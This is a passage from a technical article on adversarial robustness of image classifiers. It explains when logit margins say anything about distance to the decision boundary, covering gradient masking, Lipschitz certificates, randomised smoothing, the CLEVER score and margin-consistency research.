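| ResNet-18, masking and logit penalty | 87.64% | 62.71% | 36.92% | 43.29% |
| EfficientNet-B0, masking | 83.91% | 69.10% | 68.28% | 0.20% |
| EfficientNet-B0, masking and logit penalty | 81.18% | 48.48% | 21.89% | 28.36% |

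With masking alone, ResNet-18 seemed far more robust than the network trained with TRADES until the attacker switched to DLR. Zhang and colleagues interpret the difference as robustness that depends on the attack's objective. But the attacker can choose the objective, and both versions of Auto-PGD search the same set of allowed images. The DLR attack found adversarial examples for all but 1.28% of the images, so the network's robust accuracy is at most 1.28%. The 77.02% measured with the cross-entropy attack mostly counts images that have adversarial examples the attack failed to find.

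The penalty's effect suggests that large logits contributed to this failure. Once training discouraged them, the cross-entropy attack worked much better, reducing ResNet-18's accuracy to 36.92%. But the second experiment also changed other parts of the training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the logits' scale. Dividing the first network's logits by 10 or 100 and repeating the attack would isolate it without retraining.

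The penalty also seems to have left ResNet-18 with some robustness, since DLR no longer succeeded on almost every image, but how much is uncertain. The network's accuracies under two attacks on the same loss differ by 26 points, which shows that the 20-step attack was far too weak, and Zhang and colleagues didn't run the full AutoAttack. The network's robust accuracy is at most 36.92%, and could be lower if the DLR attack succeeds on some of the images where the cross-entropy attack failed.

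## When a logit margin does say something about distance

A logit margin supports a claim about distance in two situations. If someone has proved a limit on how fast the logits can change, dividing the margin by that limit gives, for every input, a distance within which the model's answer can't change. If someone has measured distances for a sample of inputs and found that larger margins go with larger distances, the margin can rank further inputs to the same model by distance, though it may be wrong for any one of them.

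### A guaranteed minimum distance

Let L be a Lipschitz constant of the logits in the L2 norm. For any two images x and x′, this means

‖z(x) − z(x′)‖₂ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖₂

Suppose a change δ to the image moves the logits by Δ. The gap between the predicted class a and another class j then changes by Δₐ − Δⱼ. For any two numbers, the size of their difference is at most √2 times the square root of the sum of their squares, so

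|Δₐ − Δⱼ| ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖₂ ≤ √2 · L · ‖δ‖₂

Every gap starts at m(x) or more, so no class can catch up with a until √2 · L · ‖δ‖₂ reaches m(x). This gives a lower bound on the input margin:

d(x) ≥ m(x) / (√2 · L)

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, use this bound to certify images. The factor √2 can't be smaller in general. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* points out that lowering the logit of a and raising that of j by the same amount, while leaving the others unchanged, reaches the bound.

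If L = 10, the bound for the image of a 7 with a logit margin of 9.5 is 9.5 / 14.1 = 0.67, so no change with an L2 size below 0.67 can alter the answer. A change of ε to each of the 784 pixels has an L2 size of 28ε, so the guarantee also covers all changes of less than 0.024 per pixel, or about six brightness levels out of 255.

Multiplying the logits by 100 raises the margin to 950 and the Lipschitz constant to 1,000, so the bound is still 0.67. Similarly, *LiST* (2026) notes that dividing the logits by a temperature T divides their Lipschitz constant by T.

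The bound can be smaller than the true distance even when L is exact. The first linear classifier in the earlier table had a gap of 4, a weight difference of length 2 and a distance of 2. If its two weight vectors are opposites of length 1, then L = √2 and the bound is exactly 2. If one vector has length 2 and the other is zero, then L = 2 and the bound drops to 1.41, although the decision boundary hasn't moved. Tsuzuku and colleagues avoid this problem with a second version, which bounds the Lipschitz constant of only the layers before the last one. It then divides each gap by the product of that Lipschitz bound and the length of the weight difference between the two classes.

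### Computing and training with the bound

Calculating the exact Lipschitz constant of a deep network is NP-hard, so certificates use an upper bound. Tsuzuku and colleagues bound each layer separately, then multiply the bounds of consecutive layers and add the bounds of branches whose outputs are summed. The product is usually far larger than the true constant, because consecutive layers seldom stretch the same direction most.

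On a small network with ordinary training, the computed L was about 40 times the steepest slope that Tsuzuku and colleagues could find anywhere. Replacing that overall slope with the steepest slope near each image would have improved the bound by a further factor of only 1.13. The distance at which DeepFool found an adversarial example was still 1.82 times this local bound. Together, these factors make the guaranteed distance roughly an eightieth of DeepFool's, so the guarantee is valid but rarely useful.

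Their training method increases the guaranteed distance. Before computing the loss, it adds √2 · c · L to every logit except the correct one, where c is a distance the user chooses. The correct logit then has to exceed the others by enough to guarantee the distance c. Scaling up the logits doesn't help the network meet this requirement, because L and the added term grow by the same factor. Computing L takes about as much computation as adding one image to each training batch. If c is very large, the best solution is a constant function, which is perfectly robust but useless because it gives the same answer for every input.

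Another approach is to design every layer so that the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) show in *Pay attention to your loss* that this constraint doesn't limit which decision boundaries a network can represent, because dividing any network's logits by its Lipschitz constant gives a 1-Lipschitz function with the same boundary. They also trained a 1-Lipschitz network to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels, which shows that it can fit an arbitrary boundary.

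For two classes, such a network can have a single output f(x) whose sign gives the class, and the input margin is then at least |f(x)|. Béthune and colleagues also describe a function for which |f(x)| is exactly the distance to the boundary. A single gradient step of length |f(x)| reaches the boundary of this function, so an attack that is easy to find does not show that the classifier is weak. Nobody can construct this function for the most accurate possible classifier, because that classifier is unknown.

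Temperature has a different effect in these networks than in defensive distillation. An ordinary network trained at a high temperature can simply enlarge its logits to compensate. A 1-Lipschitz network can't, so the temperature changes which boundary it learns. Béthune and colleagues use a parameter τ that multiplies the logits and is therefore 1/T. At a low T, a small gap is enough to bring the loss close to zero, and training concentrates on the images that the network still gets wrong. At a high T, the two-class loss is approximately

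loss ≈ log 2 − g / (2T)

where g is the correct class's lead, negative if the network is wrong. Training then maximises the average lead, even if some images end up on the wrong side. Béthune and colleagues prove that in the extreme case the error can approach one half, although the two classes don't overlap at all.

They blame the usual temperature, T = 1, for part of the poor accuracy that others had reported for 1-Lipschitz networks. With a better temperature, a small convolutional network reached 88.2% on CIFAR-10. The experiments in *LiST* fit this account, because a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 was much less accurate than one with a constant of 32.

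### Averaging over random noise

Randomised smoothing limits the slope without any constraint on the network's layers. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets the predicted class. If p is above one half, the answer can't change within an L2 distance of

radius = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

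where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, which is 0 at p = 0.5 and 2.33 at p = 0.99. The formula works because two images that are close together have largely overlapping clouds of noisy copies, so p can't change abruptly between them. More precisely, Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, whatever the network does. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 1.16.

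The probability p is a share of votes, not a softmax output. Multiplying the network's logits by 100 doesn't change any votes, so the radius stays the same. The calculation doesn't use an attacker's gradients either.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved a tight guarantee of this kind in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). Their ImageNet classifier had a certified accuracy of 49% for L2 changes smaller than 0.5. This is a small limit, since altering a single colour value by half its range reaches it. At the time, no other certified defence had worked on ImageNet.

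The guarantee applies to the majority vote, not to the original network on a clean image. It is also probabilistic, as *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) notes, because the program can only estimate p from a finite sample. Even if the network assigns all of 100,000 noisy copies to the same class, this shows only that p is above 0.99993, at a 0.1% risk of error, so the certified radius can't exceed about 3.8σ. A larger σ raises this limit but also makes the noisy copies harder to classify.

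### Estimated bounds and the CLEVER score

CLEVER, a robustness score from 2018, estimates the slope instead of bounding it. It computes the gradient of the gap at many random points near the image, then uses extreme value theory to estimate the steepest slope in the neighbourhood from the steepest slopes in the sample. Dividing the gap at the image by this estimate gives the score, which is meant to approximate a lower bound on the input margin for networks too large to certify.

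Goodfellow (2018) objected in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". Goodfellow showed that gradient masking makes CLEVER overestimate the distance, just as it does with attacks, so neither can supply the lower bound that a security guarantee needs.

If a network first rounds each pixel to a few brightness levels, its output is constant between the rounding thresholds, so the gradient is zero at almost every random point. Dividing the gap by an estimated slope of zero gives an infinite distance, although a tiny change that moves several pixels over a threshold may change the answer. The score can also be too high without rounding. Suppose the gap is 4 and falls by only 0.1 per unit of distance almost everywhere, but drops by 8 within a very thin layer at a distance of 0.5. Random points will probably miss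 the layer, and the estimate of 4 / 0.1 = 40 is then about 80 times too large.

*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) argues that saturated probabilities don't affect the CLEVER score, because it uses the logits, and that the score is likely to escape a small region of masked gradients, because it samples many points. The argument about logits is correct for defensive distillation, since larger logits enlarge the logit gap and its slope by the same factor. The argument about sampling gives no guarantee, since it shows only that escape is likely. The paper also names layers without a derivative, such as rounding, as a remaining concern.

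### Training to enlarge the margin

Some training methods try to increase the ratio of logit gap to slope, or the logit margin itself. A larger ratio after training can mean that the boundary is farther from the input, or only that the ratio has become a worse estimate of that distance.

Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025), in *Does simple trump complex?*, trained a 16-layer network on CIFAR-10 with the loss that Elsayed and colleagues designed to enlarge the first-order distance estimate. They then added an initial period of ordinary training and an exponential penalty that gives the most weight to the smallest estimated distances. For comparison, they used Dynamics-Aware Robust Training (DyART), which searches for a nearby boundary point and calculates how its distance changes with the network's weights. The table gives accuracy when each pixel can change by up to 8/255.

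| Training | No attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.24% | 0% | 0% |
| First-order estimate | 87.35% | 14.29% | 0% |
| First-order estimate, ordinary start and exponential penalty | 83.60% | 49.26% | 0.13% |
| DyART | 72.81% | 33.52% | 33.24% |

Every variant of the first-order method is more robust than the ordinary network against the cross-entropy attack, but AutoAttack succeeded on practically every image. Brooks and colleagues' conclusion that the variants are more robust therefore holds only for the cross-entropy attack.

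The scale of the logits may explain the difference. To save computation, Elsayed and colleagues' loss treats the slope in the denominator as a constant when it updates the weights. Training therefore raises the estimate by widening the logit gap, and the update doesn't discourage a steeper slope. Large logits would then disable the cross-entropy attack, as they did after defensive distillation. Brooks and colleagues don't report the size of the logits, but repeating the attack with the logits divided by 10 or 100 would test this explanation. They attribute DyART's better result to calculating more accurately how the distance depends on the weights. A more accurate distance didn't help on its own. When they replaced the first-order estimate with a boundary search but kept the simplified update, accuracy under the cross-entropy attack was only 5.40%.

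*Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (Khazem, 2026) penalises logit margins below 1 and adds a term that keeps predictions stable when the image gets slightly noisier or blurrier. On CIFAR-100, the mean logit margin rose by 58%, from 2.31 to 3.64, and the estimated sensitivity of the logits fell by 28%. The ratio of margin to sensitivity rose from 0.47 to 1.03. Rescaling the logits would have left this ratio unchanged, so inflated logits can't explain the rise. The figures need some caution because Khazem lists exactly the same two mean margins for two different architectures.

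Even if the figures are right, the ratio isn't a safe distance, because Khazem measured the average movement of the logits under random noise and a guarantee needs the largest possible movement. For a linear classifier with 3,072 inputs, the slope in the worst direction is about 70 times the average slope in random directions. Khazem acknowledges that the method gives no certificate. The tests covered calibration and common image corruptions, and a 50-layer network's accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images rose from 39.9% to 43.5%. The tests didn't include adversarial attacks, so the effect on the input margin is unknown.

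### Ranking inputs within one model

A monitoring system may not need to know how far an image is from the boundary. It may only need to know which images are closest, so that it can send them to a person or run a slow attack on them. Ngnawé and colleagues call a model margin-consistent if, for any two inputs x₁ and x₂,

d(x₁) ≤ d(x₂) exactly when m(x₁) ≤ m(x₂)

They prove that margin consistency is necessary and sufficient for such a system to work. If a model has it, then for every perturbation size ε there is a threshold λ such that the inputs with a logit margin of at most λ are exactly the ones that a change of size ε can flip. If a model lacks it, some input A is closer to the boundary than an input B but has at least as large a logit margin. For an ε between their two distances, a change of size ε can flip A but not B, yet any threshold that flags A also flags B.

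Real networks satisfy the definition only approximately, so Ngnawé and colleagues measured how closely the two rankings agree. They used FAB, the minimum-distance attack in AutoAttack, to estimate L∞ input margins for the 10,000 test images on 32 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks. As a check, they calculated robust accuracy at 8/255 from these distances, which differed from AutoAttack's figure by an average of 1.3 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and 0.48 for CIFAR-100.

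Kendall's correlation between the rankings is the share of image pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. A correlation of 0.75 means that the logit margin orders 87.5% of pairs correctly. For 30 of the 32 networks, the correlation was between 0.68 and 0.85. The two exceptions, at 0.28 and 0.43, came from MMA training and DyART, both designed to enlarge the input margin directly.

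The table shows how this affects detection on CIFAR-10. The last column gives the share of robust images that a system would wrongly flag with a threshold high enough to catch 95% of vulnerable images.

| Network | Robust accuracy | Kendall correlation | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 36.9% | 0.75 | 23.2% |
| Most robust network in the study | 67.7% | 0.73 | 17.9% |
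| MMA, logit margin | 41.4% | 0.28 | 82.6% |
| MMA, learned score | 41.4% | 0.57 | 51.1% |
| DyART, logit margin | 63.9% | 0.43 | 83.4% |
| DyART, learned score | 63.9% | 0.62 | 33.0% |

The learned score comes from a small extra network that Ngnawé and colleagues trained on 5,000 training images to predict the FAB distance from the last-layer features. Its success shows that the features of the two exceptional networks contain information about distance that the logit margin loses. The false alarm rates are still high for practical use.

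A consistent ranking also makes it possible to estimate robustness by attacking fewer images. Ngnawé and colleagues attacked 500 random images, chose the logit margin threshold that best separated the vulnerable ones from the rest, and counted the correctly classified test images above it. This gave a good estimate of robust accuracy on all 10,000 images for the consistent networks, but not for the MMA and DyART networks.

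### Why the rankings agree

A Lipschitz bound doesn't explain the agreement, because it still allows an image with a small margin to be further from the boundary than one with a large margin, as in the earlier example with slopes of 2 and 40.

The ratio m(x) / d(x) is the average rate at which the logit margin falls along the shortest path to the boundary. If this rate were the same for every image, ranking images by margin would give the same order as ranking them by distance. Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that adversarially trained networks come close to a constant rate because their earlier layers act locally as an isometry, a mapping that preserves distances up to a common factor. These layers would need to preserve distances only in the directions that lead to the boundary.

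Their evidence is indirect. For each image, they measured the distance in feature space between the image and its nearest adversarial example. This distance correlated with both the input margin and the logit margin, as the hypothesis predicts. They also ruled out one alternative source of disagreement, the unequal spacing of the classes' weight vectors. Correcting for it raised the correlation for the MMA network only from 0.28 to 0.32.

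It is unclear why the two methods that enlarge input margins break the pattern. They may push many images to a similar distance from the boundary, which would make the order among them almost arbitrary. Alternatively, FAB may find the nearest boundary less reliably on these networks. This second explanation is plausible for MMA, because gradient attacks overestimated the robustness of an MMA network in the comparison by Yu and colleagues.

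### Where the ranking fails

Ranking images by logit margin is useful only if some images are robust and others aren't. In an ordinary network, an attacker can change the predicted class of practically every image at the usual perturbation sizes, so there are almost no robust images to distinguish from the rest.

Checking for margin consistency also requires an attack that estimates distances well. If masked gradients make FAB overestimate the distances, a high or low correlation is little evidence for or against margin consistency, so the tests for masking have to come first.

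Very long training could destroy the relationship between logit margin and distance. When training continues long after the training error reaches zero, the features of all images in a class tend to converge on a single point, which is called neural collapse. If the collapse were complete, all images in a class would have the same logit margin, whatever their distance from the boundary. Ngnawé and colleagues note that real networks don't collapse completely, and leave the effect on margin consistency to future work.

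They measured the correlation on test images from the same source as the training data, and they don't claim it holds for images from elsewhere or images designed by an attacker. The adversarial examples that FAB found had tiny logit margins. In the network with standard adversarial training, 99% of the margins were below 0.06, while the detection threshold was 11.04. But FAB stops at the boundary, and an attacker can move past it to get a larger margin, as Carlini and Wagner did by raising κ.

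*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* reports results for 14 ordinary CIFAR-10 networks attacked by projected gradient descent with changes of up to 8/255. An attacked image had higher confidence than a clean one in about 98% of pairs. A margin threshold therefore can't identify images that an attacker has already flipped, though it can identify clean images that an attacker could flip.

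*Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity* (Sabouri Rad, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to microscope slides of lung tumours. It gives slides with small logit margins more weight in training, and reports Kendall correlations of 0.88 on training data and 0.64 on validation data. These correlations measure the alignment between feature space and logits, and some alignment is expected in any network because the last layer is linear. They don't measure how much an attacker would have to change the slide itself.

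### A statistical guarantee for mild changes

The same 2026 paper on perturbation consistency also derives a guarantee that requires neither a Lipschitz constant nor an attack. The user applies a fixed list of mild changes to each image in an unlabelled set and records √2 times the largest resulting shift in the logits. The changes in the experiments were a 2-degree rotation, slight brightness and contrast adjustments, weak noise, blur and JPEG compression.

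For a 5% risk, the user sets a threshold at about the 95th percentile of the recorded values and certifies any new image whose logit margin exceeds it. The probability that an image is certified and one of the listed changes still changes its predicted class is then at most 5%. Multiplying the logits by a positive constant multiplies the threshold by the same constant, so the same images are certified.

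The guarantee held in all 84 test runs, but the share of images it certified varied. At the 5% level, that share was 63.5% for vision transformers on STL-10, a set of larger photographs, and 1.2% for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. The guarantee requires new images to come from the same source as the calibration images, and it covers only the listed changes, which don't include adversarial ones.

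### Comparing one model with another

Logit margins can rank images well within a model but still rank different models in the wrong order. *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* (Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues, 2021) compared 18-layer networks with ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The ordinary network classified 94.5% of clean images correctly and none under attack. The adversarially trained network classified 74.0% of clean images correctly and 41.5% under attack, yet its logit margins were much smaller, with many close to zero and few above 5.

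The network with the larger logit margins failed on every image. Within the adversarially trained network, though, images with larger margins were much more likely to survive an attack. These observations are compatible because training changed the slope as well as the margin.

Seguin and colleagues go further and say that robust responses overall require small gaps. This can't be literally true, because multiplying the robust network's logits by 100 would make its gaps 100 times larger and leave it just as robust. They also observed that the adversarially trained networks developed large logits on the training images late in training but stayed robust.

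Ngnawé and colleagues found that thresholds also differ among robust networks. To catch 95% of the images vulnerable at 8/255, they needed a threshold of 11.04 for an 18-layer network with standard adversarial training, but only 2.83 for another 18-layer network that was considerably more robust. An image with a logit margin of 5 would count as vulnerable in the first network and robust in the second.

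We also cannot use one model's margins to rank the images for another. Seguin and colleagues ranked the images in each class by each network's confidence. For 11.8% of the images, the ranks from an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one differed by more than half the length of the list. Between two adversarially trained networks, 1.1% of the images differed by that much.

### What each kind of evidence permits

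| What someone has established about the model | What its logit margin permits |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the logits | No claim about distance |
| A proved Lipschitz constant L in the L2 norm | A guaranteed minimum distance of m(x) / (√2 · L) for any input |
| An estimated slope, from one gradient or from CLEVER | A rough guess that may be too high or too low, to check with attacks |
| Votes on noisy copies of the input | No use of the margin; the vote share gives a radius for the smoothed classifier, with a stated risk of error |
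| Strong rank correlation with distances from a reliable attack | Ranking and flagging of unaltered inputs from the same source, without a guarantee for any single input |
| Weak rank correlation with those distances | No ranking; a score learned from the features may do better |
| Logit movements under listed mild changes, on data from the same source | A limit on how often those changes flip a certified answer, but no protection against attacks |
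| Training that rewarded large logit margins | No claim until attacks that don't depend on the scale of the logits have tested the model |
| Larger logit margins than another model | No conclusion about which model is more robust |
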